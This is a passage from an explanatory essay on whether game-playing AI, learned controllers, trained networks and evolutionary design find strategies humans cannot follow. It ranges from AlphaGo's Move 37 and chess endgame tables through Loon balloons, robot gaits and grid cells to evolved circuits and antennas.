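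David Silver, who led the work, makes a stronger claim in an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce. He recalls that the program discovered all the joseki people played, then began to discard some in favour of its own. The published timeline documents only a handful of joseki, but it supports the order he describes. AlphaGo Zero had to find the human sequences before it could improve on them, although nobody had shown it any joseki.

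AlphaGo Zero's network often favored the same moves as human professionals. In positions from professional games, it picked the professional's move as the most likely 49.0% of the time after three days of training, and a larger version did so 51.3% of the time after 40 days. A network trained to imitate human games did so 54.3% of the time. These rates are high, since Go positions often have 200 or more legal moves. The self-taught program was nevertheless much stronger than the imitator and overtook it within a day. The larger version was stronger still yet matched professionals slightly more often, so the program's play did not simply become less like theirs as it improved.

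Ladders are among the first things people learn in Go, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. In a ladder, one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board, and the chase usually succeeds unless a stone in its path helps them escape. One possible reason for the delay is that AlphaGo Zero's network combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, which makes it harder to connect a chase in one corner with a stone in another. Reading half a ladder correctly also gains a player nothing, so the program could not easily learn the skill in small steps. A rule that is simple for people, such as following the diagonal, may therefore be hard for a network to find.

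The original AlphaGo had trained on human games and usually played known joseki, but it sometimes departed from them. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Hui, 2017) explains several of its new ideas. Players had avoided the 3-3 invasion early in the game because the textbook sequence gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo left out the last few exchanges of that sequence, which made its corner slightly less secure but gave the opponent less influence. In another joseki, it let the opponent build a powerful wall in return for territory, because it evaluated the wall as worth less than it looked. Humans could learn these new strategies. Professionals soon tried both in official games, and Kim Jiseok of South Korea won with the second.

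Some departures broke Go proverbs. According to one, stones on the second line from the edge lead only to defeat, because they surround so little territory. In one game, AlphaGo played six stones along that line and gained about four points of territory. The stones also kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo slowly wore down White's influence and won. The proverb is good advice in most positions, but a player who can judge the whole board accurately can find the exceptions.

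### Move 37

The most famous exception came in March 2016, in AlphaGo's second game against Lee. On move 37, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Silver recalls that players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo made it on the fifth, which lets the opponent take more territory underneath. AlphaGo's search chose the move even though its network trained to predict expert moves estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000.

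Michael Redmond, a professional commentating on the game, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, assuming somebody had entered it wrongly. Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo and watched from London, told Dharna and colleagues that he and his colleagues spent the next hour or two discussing what the program's plan could be. AlphaGo won the game, and the move became a symbol of machine creativity. Ten years later, Hassabis (2026), the head of Google DeepMind, still presented it in *From games to biology and beyond* as the sign that AI was ready for real scientific problems.

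The move looks less strange today. The main developer of KataGo, a stronger and freely available Go program, discussed it in an online thread titled *what was so great about move 37*. A recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. By modern programs' estimates, it barely changed either side's chances of winning, and other moves were about equally good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have played the same move after one other exchange.

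AlphaGo's figure of one in 10,000 was a prediction of how likely a human expert was to play the move, while KataGo's 25% is the preference of a network that learned mainly from self-play. The difference between them therefore does not show that people have become thousands of times more likely to play it. But KataGo's figure suggests that finding the move takes good judgement rather than an enormous search.

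Players can explain in general terms that the move gives up some territory at the side for a position that should be useful later in the centre. They have more trouble explaining why the trade was good in that position and would be bad in a similar one. KataGo's developer, a strong amateur, doubts that anyone could give a practical explanation in words. The continuations are fairly simple, but choosing among them depends on a feeling for which positions will turn out well over the next 50 to 100 moves. On this account, professionals who now find the move natural have mostly absorbed it through practice with programs.

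Silver says that people now regard the move as reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge. So the move was novel, but people could learn it. They understand it only partly, since few could say in advance where a similar move will work.

### Solving chess endings backwards

Go hasn't been solved, so Move 37 can't be checked against a solution. But computers have solved every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings, by working backwards from the end of the game. The method is easier to see in a simpler game, where two players take turns removing one or two coins from a pile and whoever takes the last coin wins.

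- With no coins left, the player to move has already lost.
- With one or two coins, the player to move takes them all and wins.
- With three coins, either move leaves the opponent one or two, so the player to move loses.
- With four or five coins, the player to move can leave three and wins.

In general, a position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It is lost if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins.

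For chess, the computer starts with every possible checkmate and applies the same rules. Suppose White has a king on b6 and a rook on c1, Black has only a king on b8, and it is Black's turn. Black's only legal move is to a8, and White then checkmates by moving the rook to c8, so the computer marks the position as lost for Black. It then marks as won every position from which White can reach this one, such as the one with White's king on b5. It continues until it can mark nothing more, and the remaining positions are draws. The finished table, called an endgame tablebase, gives the result of every position and usually a measure of how far away the win is.

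The table for the coin game reduces to one short rule: leave the opponent a multiple of three. Some chess tables nearly reduce to rules as well. A king and rook can always beat a lone king within 16 moves, and beginners learn to do it by using the rook to confine the lone king to an ever smaller area. Their method differs from perfect play on many moves and often takes longer, but it still wins.

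The tables have rarely overturned the accepted verdict on an important ending, but they did for two bishops against a knight. Players had long thought that the knight could usually draw by using a defensive position that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published in 1851. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson calculated the whole ending and proved that the bishops generally win. The win can take up to 66 moves, but tournament rules let a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so some of these wins would not count in a real game.

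Other wins are far longer. A rook and knight can need 262 moves to beat two knights. In 2012, researchers at Moscow State University found the longest win with seven pieces, which takes 549 moves. For long stretches of these wins, a person can see no progress. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said of the 262-move win that a grandmaster would be no better at such endings than somebody who had learned chess the day before. The reason for every move in the table is that it leads to the fastest win, but knowing this does not help anyone predict the next move.

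These wins are the best candidates for alien strategies in chess, because they are certainly correct and experts cannot explain them. Part of their strangeness may come from what the tables optimise. If one move wins in 80 moves and another wins in 82, a table that minimises length always lists the first as best, even if the second belongs to a plan that people could follow. When only the result matters, more moves are acceptable, and some may lead to a win that is easier to understand. Few people have studied the 549-move win long enough to rule out an easier alternative. The two-bishops ending is better evidence of an alien strategy, because an expert seriously tried to master it.

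### Michie's human window

That attempt grew out of the work of Donald Michie, a machine-learning pioneer who wanted to judge explanations by how much people improved. Michie saw endgames as a trade-off between memory and calculation. A program can store the right move for every position and calculate nothing, but a table for seven pieces may fill more than 100 terabytes. It can instead store only the rules of chess and work out everything else each time, which may take billions of steps. People can't remember that much or calculate that fast, so they need a moderate number of patterns and rules that they can combine with a little calculation. Michie called this middle range the human window.

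van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, connect the idea to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. van Emden and Vellino argue that a similar objection does apply to a test of intelligence based on a chess endgame. Somebody who looked up every move in a complete table would play perfectly without understanding chess. On their view, a machine whose knowledge resembled a human's would need to store it in a form that fits the human window.

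Experiments with strong players showed how quickly perfect play in an ending can depart from what humans know. In the late 1970s, the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with queen against rook while Thompson's table defended. Players considered this ending a fairly routine win for the queen, but Browne failed to win within 50 moves from a position that perfect play wins in 31. After about two weeks of study, he tried again from a similar position and captured the rook on the 50th move. The table defended in ways that no human opponent had, so players had never properly tested the usual advice.

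Michie's colleagues Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett ran similar tests on rook against knight and found that strong players often missed the best moves against a perfect opponent. Michie then turned to endings so complex that experts had no useful concepts for them. In the 1980s he invited John Roycroft, a British authority on composed endgames, to study two bishops against a knight with the help of Thompson's table. Roycroft could divide the win into stages but could describe what only some of them achieved, and even after long study he could not win the ending reliably. This was one expert working on one ending, but he had far more time and better material than most participants in studies of machine explanations.

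A table can also seem opaque because of how a program summarises it, as with the endgame decision trees that chess experts struggled to follow. Shapiro developed an alternative called structured induction, in which chess experts first broke the problem into smaller questions. A program then learned a short rule for each question from the experts' examples. The rules were readable and correctly classified positions that players of international master standard found difficult.

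This suggests that some knowledge lies outside the human window only until somebody finds a good way to divide it into smaller questions. But people chose those questions themselves, which requires some idea of which ones are useful. Roycroft's difficulty was that nobody knew the useful questions for parts of the two-bishops ending. Classifying a position as won is also easier than playing 66 accurate moves to win it.

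### Where short rules stop working

Chess and Go programs tend to match human play where a short rule captures most of what matters. Piece values in chess are the clearest example. Five numbers are enough to judge most exchanges, and a program that gets them badly wrong soon loses, so it learns them early in self-play. Once both players know these values, they decide few games. The remaining advantage comes from exceptions and fine differences between positions, which are harder to put into a rule.

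In the longest chess endgames, endgame tables' advantage over people comes from calculation. A move can matter because of its effect a hundred moves later, and no known pattern lets a player avoid calculating the moves in between. People's judgment of whether an ending is won or drawn often matches the tables, even when they would play it differently.

This explanation fits Go less neatly. According to KataGo's developer, modern programs are strongest in calm positions with many reasonable moves, where they judge small advantages better than any person. They are weakest at long, exact tactical sequences, which professionals still sometimes calculate better. Move 37 was a matter of judgement in this sense, but that judgement came from calculation during training. AlphaGo Zero explored 1,600 continuations for each move in its 4.9 million training games. If those games averaged 200 moves, it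 explored more than a trillion continuations in three days. The network condenses the results into an instant preference, which people see without the calculation behind it.

Despite these departures, a good player can follow most of what a superhuman program does. Strong chess engines still bring out their pieces, protect their kings and play openings that are older than computers. AlphaZero's piece values are close to those in beginners' books, and AlphaGo Zero's network ranked the professional's move first about half the time.

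This objection is correct about ordinary moves but less convincing as a claim about why the programs win. Many moves are obvious, so two players could agree on 38 moves out of 40 and the remaining two moves could decide the game. Human play is also no longer an independent standard. Professionals have trained with chess engines for decades and with Go programs since 2016, so they learned some of what they now recognise in a program's play from earlier programs. Amateurs have also beaten superhuman Go programs by steering them into unusual positions, which shows that familiar moves in ordinary positions don't guarantee good play in unusual ones.

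## Movement and navigation under shared physical limits

Physics sets the limits on walking, flying and finding the way home, whereas people invented the rules of chess and Go. A legged robot and a sheep both have to hold themselves up against gravity and use energy on every step. These limits shrink the near-optimal set because most ways of moving use too much energy or are too unsteady. A learner that has never seen a sheep may therefore come to walk like one, because few other gaits work as well.

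Senses can have the same effect, since an animal that can smell its food but not see it has to search differently from one that can see it. Noise rules out tactics that need exact measurements, and the surroundings determine which problems come up. Showing that a shared limit caused a resemblance is much harder than naming the limit after noticing the resemblance. The best evidence comes from experiments that change the limit and keep the rest of the training the same.

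### Balloons that steer by changing height

Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, flew balloons through the stratosphere to provide internet access until it closed in 2021. A Loon balloon could pump in air to sink or let air out to rise, but it could move sideways only by drifting with the wind. If the wind blows towards the north-east at 10 metres per second at one height, and towards the south-east at the same speed at another, a balloon that spends equal time at each height travels east at about 7 metres per second on average, even though neither wind blows due east.

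Loon's human operators tended to steer its balloons as close to a straight line as they could, but its automated navigation system sometimes zigzagged and at times almost reversed course. In *1 Million Hours of Stratospheric Flight* (2019), Salvatore Candido, the company's chief technology officer, recalls that this surprised the engineers so much that they overrode the system. The first balloon they allowed to complete the manoeuvre set a record time from Puerto Rico to Peru. Candido compares it to tacking, which sailors have used for thousands of years to travel upwind. In both cases the vehicle can't head straight for its goal, so it alternates between directions in which it can travel. A boat does this by changing its angle to the wind, and a balloon by moving into a different wind.

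Other manoeuvres were less familiar. In late 2017 Candido saw four balloons waiting over empty ocean south of Puerto Rico and suspected a mistake in their instructions. But the forecasts showed that the wind was about to change and would carry them straight back to the island, sooner than the usual loop across South America would have. Balloons that had to stay over one area flew figures of eight instead of the circles Candido would have expected. The engineers had not thought of these tactics, but they understood the waiting once they looked at the forecasts.

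Engineers had largely written the control rules that produced all of these manoeuvres. In 2020 Marc Bellemare and colleagues at Google and Loon published a controller trained by reinforcement learning on tens of millions of hours of simulated flight. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido 2020) describes its flight tests. Over Peru in July 2019, it kept its balloon closer to a target on the ground than the older controller, StationSeeker, kept a balloon flying nearby. The team then tested a later version over the equatorial Pacific, where StationSeeker was known to do very well. Over 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours, the learned controller kept its balloons within 50 km of a fixed point more often than StationSeeker did, and used less power.

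The learned controller also tacked, smoothly enough to impress the engineers watching, but it approached the target more slowly than StationSeeker and drifted inside the area for as long as it could. StationSeeker flew towards the target quickly, often overshot and had to turn back, tracing figures of eight. This pattern therefore resulted from StationSeeker's speed as well as from the wind, whereas tacking appeared under both controllers.

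This is a company's account of its own product, and Candido picked the manoeuvres that stood out. Nobody has reported how often the controllers did something ordinary. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) released a public benchmark based on the task, so outside researchers can now run such counts themselves.

### Scents, rising air and houses in the dark

An insect looking for the source of a smell also depends on the wind. Turbulence breaks the scent into patches, so a stronger whiff doesn't reliably mean the source is closer. But the source usually lies upwind. Moths and flies surge upwind when they smell something and sweep from side to side when they lose the scent.

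In 2023 Satpreet Singh and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry information forward in time, to find the source of a simulated odour plume. The agents sensed only the odour and wind where they were, and controlled their turning and speed. They learned to surge and sweep, much as insects do. When the wind shifted, they tended to follow the bent line of the plume instead of flying straight upwind. Biologists can now look for this behaviour in real insects.

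Massimo Vergassola and colleagues had produced similar paths in 2007 without any training. Their simulated searcher calculated which move would yield the most information about the source's location, and it zigzagged like a moth. Since the two methods work so differently, the similarity of their paths suggests that the task itself favours this kind of search.

Gautam Reddy, Vergassola and others later studied gliders, which, like soaring birds, gain height by circling in columns of warm rising air. In simulations published in 2016, gliders trained in stronger turbulence learned more cautious policies. Two years later the group trained a real glider with a two-metre wingspan, using experience pooled over several days of flights. It relied on changes in the upward speed of the air and on the twisting force produced when air rises faster under one wing than the other. Birds could plausibly feel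 both, although the experiment doesn't show that they use them.

Erik Wijmans and colleagues trained blind simulated agents to reach a given point in buildings they had never visited, using only information about their own movement. The agents succeeded about 95% of the time. They followed walls, as a person might in a dark house, and used memories of about 1,000 earlier steps.

The researchers could also reconstruct rough floor plans from the agents' memories, which left out detours that had led nowhere. The reconstruction alone would be modest evidence, since a network can find good routes even when its internal street map makes no sense. But when the researchers gave one agent's memory to another, the second agent took shortcuts that the first had not, which it could only have done if the memory held usable information about the layout.

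### Changing the cost of a step

In 2017 Nicolas Heess and colleagues at DeepMind trained simulated bodies to cross obstacle courses. The humanoid learned to run and jump, but it flung its arms about in a way that few people would. The reward depended mostly on forward progress but included a small penalty for effort, which people sometimes overlook when describing the work. A simulated arm doesn't get tired, so the humanoid could keep making movements that would soon exhaust a person.

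Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, made energy a larger part of the problem. They trained controllers in simulation for a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg, and then ran them on the real machine. The reward at each moment was

speed term − 0.04 × Σ (torque × joint speed) + survival bonus

where the speed term falls when the robot misses its target speed, drifts sideways or turns, and Σ adds up the mechanical power of the 12 motors. No part of the reward mentioned the order in which the feet should land.

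The researchers trained a separate controller for each of three speeds. At the lowest speed, the robot walked, moving one foot after another. At the middle speed, it trotted, with diagonally opposite feet landing together. At the highest speed, it bounced and spent about half of each cycle in the air. Horses also change gait as they speed up, and measurements from 1981 showed that each gait uses less energy than the others over a certain range of speeds.

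| Target speed | Learned gait | Energy per metre, learned controller | Energy per metre, gait set by engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The engineers' version (the last column) followed a fixed order of footfalls, and its leg swings were not optimized to save energy, so it was fairly easy to beat. The more informative comparisons came from removing parts of the training. Without the penalty for energy use, every controller made the robot tap its feet rapidly, which could have burned out a real robot's motors, and one robot fell off the simulated terrain after four seconds. With the penalty but on perfectly flat ground, all ten training attempts produced tilted, unstable gaits. The regular gaits appeared only when the robot trained with the penalty on slightly bumpy ground. On much rougher ground,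 the robot took irregular steps, as animals do.

Minimizing energy use mattered a great deal, but it did not produce the gaits by itself. The designers also ended any simulated run in which the body sank below 28 cm or leaned too far, which discouraged crawling, and the robot already had four legs arranged like a sheep's. When Fu and colleagues tried to train one controller for all speeds from scratch, it learned only to walk and trot. It kept trotting at speeds where bouncing would have used less energy, so training does not always find the most efficient gait.

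Fu and colleagues also compared the robot with animals using the Froude number, v²/gh, where v is speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is hip height. Animals of similar shape but different size tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number. The robot's values for its three gaits were 0.059, 0.316 and 1.110, very close to the values of 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10 for sheep. But the researchers chose the robot's three target speeds, which largely determine its Froude numbers, so the match is less impressive than it looks. A stronger test would let the robot switch gaits without preset switching points and measure the speeds at which it does so.

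A much simpler model supports the same conclusion about energy. In 2006 Manoj Srinivasan and Andy Ruina searched for the way to move a single weight on two massless legs using the least energy. The search found a walk at low speeds, a bouncing run at high speeds, and a third gait in between that people don't normally use. Real legs have muscles, tendons and mass that the model left out, so an optimizer that shares one of an animal's limits can still find a gait the animal doesn't use.

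### Training an artificial ear

In a 2021 study of pitch, Mark Saddler, Ray Gonzalez and Josh McDermott varied neural networks' senses and surroundings separately. They trained the networks to estimate how fast a sound repeats, which people mostly hear as its pitch. The networks received a detailed simulation of the signals the inner ear sends to the brain, and they were trained on speech and music mixed with background noise. The best networks reproduced many results from experiments on human listeners. For instance, they were more accurate when a sound contained its lower harmonics, the slower of the vibrations that make up a musical note.

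The researchers then made the timing of the simulated ear's signals less precise, and the networks' judgements became less like people's. The same happened when they restored the ear but trained the networks on artificial sounds or on sounds without their usual range of frequencies.

This is stronger evidence than a match in overall accuracy, because two systems are unlikely to do poorly on the same sounds by coincidence. Nobody could run this experiment on people, since it would mean raising children with altered ears in a world of synthetic tones.

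### Grid cells

These comparisons all concern behaviour. A stronger claim is that shared limits also lead networks and brains to the same internal workings, but the best-known evidence for it is disputed.

In 2005 neuroscientists reported cells in rats' brains that fire whenever the animal stands at any point of a regular hexagonal lattice, formed by the corners of equilateral triangles tiling the floor. These grid cells are grouped into several modules, each with its own spacing. Cells in the same module share one lattice, shifted by different amounts. Grid cells seem to help with path integration, which is tracking your position by adding up your own movements. The shifted lattices suit this job well because if you know which cell in a module is active and which way the animal steps, you know which cell fires next, wherever in the room the animal is.

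In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to do path integration and reported that grid-like units emerged. Cueva and Wei (2018) reported something similar in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*. If grid cells follow from the task, the networks rediscovered a solution that had already evolved.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how often networks trained to track position develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track a simulated animal in an arena 2.2 metres square, varying the network type, the training method and the format in which the networks reported position. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal symmetry. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 cm,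 but few passed this lenient test. The search concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before, so a wider search would probably have found them even less often.

Whether grids developed depended mostly on how the network had to report its position. They did not develop in networks that reported plain coordinates, or in networks that used a set of output units, each most active at one place and fading smoothly around it. Grids appeared when each output unit also had a ring of suppression around its preferred place. The published articles described one version of this target, but their code used another, and Schaeffer and colleagues got no grids from the version in the articles. They then tried 1,086 runs with targets close to the one in the code. Only one run did better than the original, and two runs that differed from that one only in their random starting point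 did poorly.

The reason is partly mathematical. Any pattern on a floor is a sum of waves, and a plain bump favours long waves over any particular spacing. Subtracting a wider bump, which creates the ring of suppression, weakens the longest waves and can leave one wavelength stronger than the rest. In the simplest version of the theory, that wavelength is 2π/k, where

k² = 2 ln(a_I s_I³ / a_E s_E³) / (s_I² − s_E²)

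Here a_E and s_E are the height and width of the central bump, and a_I and s_I are those of the wider one. If both widths double, k halves and the spacing of the pattern doubles. The modeller who picks the widths therefore also picks the spacing, and the experiments agreed: grid spacing grew with the width of the target, and nearly every network had only one module. When the researchers made the output units more varied, as real place cells are, the networks tracked position just as well and the grids disappeared. (Place cells are brain cells that respond to particular locations.)

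### The reply and the current state of the dispute

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, accept part of this criticism. They found that Banino's units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise, and that Cueva and Wei's grids were square. But they argue that proper hexagonal grids arise when outputs have a suppressive surround and firing rates cannot fall below zero, two conditions that a brain might plausibly meet. They tested three quite different network designs. In all three, broad outputs without a surround produced square grids, adding the surround produced irregular patterns, and ruling out negative firing rates as well produced hexagonal grids.

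The last condition can favour hexagons because a hexagonal pattern has higher peaks and shallower troughs than a square one, so less of it is lost when values can't go below zero. Two waves at right angles add up to a square pattern that ranges from −2 to 2, while three waves at 60 degrees to each other add up to a hexagonal pattern that ranges from −1.5 to 3.

One of Sorscher's three designs did no path integration and still produced hexagons. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) took this as confirmation that the grids come from the targets. Sorscher's side had also shown that grids survive changes in the target's width, but only for widths from 11 to 13 cm. The critics had tested 8 to 20 cm and found grids fragile, and they still were in larger networks that matched the published ones. The critics stress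 that needing careful settings is normal in machine learning. They object that the choices that mattered had nothing to do with tracking position and made sense only for someone who already wanted grids.

Smaller reports also found that such details matter. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) describes grids in networks with and without path integration, but only for some forms of output. The grids were square instead of hexagonal when the network learned too fast. In *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022), an attempt to repeat Banino's work produced many grid units only when the network trained on ten examples at a time, as in the original.

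Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review twenty years of this work and take a position between the two sides. They accept delicate settings, because a brain could have exactly those settings. They are more concerned about the suppressive surround, which describes real place cells less well than a plain bump does. They also show that path integration aligns the hexagonal lattices, as in the brain. Without it, a model may still produce the lattices, but they point in different directions.

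Their own calculations vary the conditions one at a time. With more neurons than places to tell apart, the best code was always a set of place cells. With few neurons, it depended on the task and on how flexibly the rest of the brain could read the code:

| With few neurons | Simple (linear) readout | Flexible (nonlinear) readout |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding position only | Place cells | Cells active in several scattered places |
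| Encoding position and path integration | One grid module | Several grid modules |

On this view, grid cells do reflect shared limits, but path integration is only one of them. A shortage of neurons, firing rates that stay above zero and a flexible readout also matter, and most of the trained networks lacked at least one of these. This fits the critics' finding that path integration alone is not enough, and later work by Schaeffer and others, who obtained several aligned modules by adding requirements to the training.

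Researchers are still using newer models to test which conditions grid-like patterns require. The network in *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) developed hexagonal patterns while learning to predict what it would sense next from its own movements. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), grid-like units appeared from every random starting point, even when the researchers gave the network no information about its motion. Successive observations changed smoothly along each path, so the network may have been able to infer its movements from them. The grids disappeared when the researchers masked too much of the input.

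Even networks with convincing grids may not use them as brains do. Dorrell and Whittington report that two teams found standard recurrent networks could still track position without their grid units. The networks relied on other units that respond in parallel bands across the floor, with each group following movement along one direction. In the leading account of the rat's brain, grid cells track position themselves, with help from cells that respond to both a lattice and a direction of travel. Measured connections between the cells match that account.

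## Evolved designs and the use of unintended loopholes

Physical limits leave a walking robot only a few good gaits. Physical laws also constrain antennas, circuits and optical instruments, but many different structures can usually do the same job. Engineers have mostly explored the structures they know how to analyse, and an optimizer can search the rest.

An engineer usually starts with a familiar type of design, calculates how it will behave and adjusts its dimensions. Inverse design starts from the desired behaviour, and a program searches for a structure that produces it. Evolutionary search is one way to do this. The designer first chooses how to encode candidates, such as a string of bits in which each bit records whether one square of a grid contains metal. The program then scores each candidate by building or simulating it. It makes new candidates by randomly changing copies of the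 best ones, and sometimes by combining parts of two candidates. A search often runs for thousands of generations.

People design an amplifier and a filter as separate parts so that they can check each one alone. An evolutionary search doesn't require this separation. It keeps any change that raises the score, including one that makes a dozen parts depend on each other. But the designer can bring human habits back in by encoding each candidate design as a list of standard parts.

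### Koza's patented circuits

John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, used genetic programming, a method that evolves computer programs. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) listed 76 results from many research groups that matched or beat human work by criteria such as equalling a patented invention. In an earlier list of 36 such results, 21 matched inventions people had already patented. Eleven of these were close enough to infringe the patent, and the other ten did the same job without infringing.

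One rediscovered design was a filter that lets slow electrical signals through and blocks fast ones. Each candidate program gave instructions for growing a simple circuit into a larger one by inserting components, splitting wires into branches or connecting distant points. The best circuit in the random first generation had a single capacitor leading to ground. Capacitors pass fast signals more easily than slow ones, so even this circuit drained away some of the unwanted signal. The final circuit was a ladder, a design George Campbell had patented in 1917. It had seven rungs, each with a capacitor to ground and a coil in the main line to hold back fast signals.

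Koza's team supplied much of what this search needed, including the list of components, the ways of connecting them, a circuit simulator and a precise target, but Koza points out that they supplied no theory of filters. The building blocks were the ones engineers use to describe any circuit to a simulator. In a similar search for lens systems, the program could only add a surface with a chosen curvature, material and distance from the previous one, which is how opticians write a lens prescription. Both programs therefore had to find the designs themselves, but they built them from terms that specialists already used. Koza notes that this also made the results readable to engineers, who could recognise the parts.

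Even with human building blocks, the searches often did not produce the human design. Koza's group tried to match six circuits patented in 2000 and 2001, and six lens systems patented between 1940 and 2000. Only one of the resulting circuits and one of the lens systems infringed the original patent. Some of the others used the same principle in a different arrangement, and some looked nothing like the original. Koza's explanation is that most specifications have many solutions and that inventors have preferences the score leaves out. This is consistent with there being many near-optimal designs.

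The evolved designs matched older inventions more often than recent ones. Of the 21 results, six were recent circuits, and ten of the other 15 infringed the patents. Basic inventions such as the ladder filter may have fewer workable alternatives than a modern circuit with elaborate requirements. But Koza's group chose which patents to try, and whether a design infringes depends partly on how broadly lawyers worded the patent.

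### NASA's bent-wire antenna

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission had three small satellites, each of which needed an antenna less than about 15 cm across that worked well over a wide range of angles. In *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003) describe two searches for such an antenna. In one, each candidate was a program with commands to add a straight piece of wire or to turn before adding the next. The program built one arm, and the computer made the antenna from four copies of that arm, set at right angles to each other.

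The program scored each antenna by multiplying three penalties: one for signal reflected back at the antenna's connection, one for weak signal across the required angles, and one for each direction in which the signal fell below a minimum. Real wires are never bent exactly as planned, so the program simulated each antenna several times with slightly different angles and thicknesses and used the worst score. This precaution also tended to produce antennas that worked over a broader range of frequencies.

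The team said the best branching design had an "unusual organic-looking structure" that expert designers would probably not have produced. In a test chamber, its signal pattern met the requirements, but its reflection was slightly over the limit, which the team blamed on the test equipment. A contractor had designed a conventional antenna with four helical wires for a somewhat different signal pattern that NASA would also accept. The two antennas were therefore not direct competitors, but the evolved one needed fewer supporting circuits and took about three person-months to develop, compared with five for the conventional one. NASA then changed the mission's requirements, and the team adapted its searches to produce new designs. The satellites were launched on March 22, 2006, according to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*.

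Standard software can calculate the antenna's signal pattern from its dimensions, so its physics is understood. It is harder to say what each bend is for, because the current in every wire affects the current in the others. The evolved program doesn't explain the bends either, since it sometimes turns a dozen times in a row where two turns would do. But NASA needed an antenna that worked, and the team tested its performance. There is no good reason to call the shape alien without a serious attempt to explain it.

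### Thompson's tone detector

Researchers did seriously try to explain how one evolved circuit worked. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a chip whose cells software can rewire, and tested every candidate on the real chip instead of in a simulator. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. It had no clock or outside components to time the signal with. A signal crosses one of the chip's cells in less than 5 billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long.

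Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set the connections and functions of 100 cells. Thompson played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and calculated

score = 1/10 × | k₁ × S₁ − k₂ × S₁₀ |

where S₁ is the circuit's output voltage added up over the bursts of the 1 kHz tone, S₁₀ is the same total for the 10 kHz tone, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that calibrate the equipment. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so either tone could be the high one. An earlier version of the score, which only checked whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, had failed because it did not reward small improvements.

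The initial population of 50 circuits had no ability at the task. After 650 generations, the best circuit handled the slow tone fairly well, and by about generation 4,100 it made no visible errors. The run took two to three weeks. Along the way, some circuits produced waveforms that Thompson says would look absurd to a digital designer. The cells were built to act as logic gates that are either on or off, but their transistors can take any voltage in between, and the score did not penalize circuits for using those voltages.

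Thompson tested which cells mattered by fixing them at constant values one at a time and keeping each change that did no harm. This left 32 cells. A few of these had no connected path to the output, but fixing their values still made the circuit work less well. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

Retellings have exaggerated how fragile the circuit was. It worked perfectly across the 10°C range it had experienced during evolution and made some errors outside it, although Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only at the laboratory's temperature. The circuit did depend on details of its particular piece of silicon, and its score fell by about 7% when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations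 restored perfect performance.

Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later tried to work out how the circuit worked. They found that the output changed only right after the input dropped from high to low, and that it depended on how long the input had been high. Yet the whole circuit settled into a fixed state within 20 billionths of a second of the input going high, so something was storing that duration while the circuit was inactive. They looked for hidden activity in the power consumption and in signals inside the chip, and built a detector for extremely short pulses, but found nothing.

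Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced the effect. Thompson and Layzell guessed that a small unintended store of charge in the chip was slowly filling or draining, but they could not confirm it. They made more progress with the rest of the circuit by studying its earliest ancestor that could distinguish the tones. After a pulse, this ancestor oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. They could then explain how later parts turned a similar difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells lay along the paths of signals whose timing was critical.

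The circuit is mostly explained, except for the mechanism that makes it work. That mechanism is a fair candidate for an alien strategy, though only a few people have studied it. The partial explanation still showed that errors are very unlikely to build up over time, because the circuit returns to the same state in every cycle. A few minutes of testing could not have shown this. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reports a newer tone detector evolved on a current chip, so other researchers can now study the same kind of circuit.

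### Radio chips that look like QR codes

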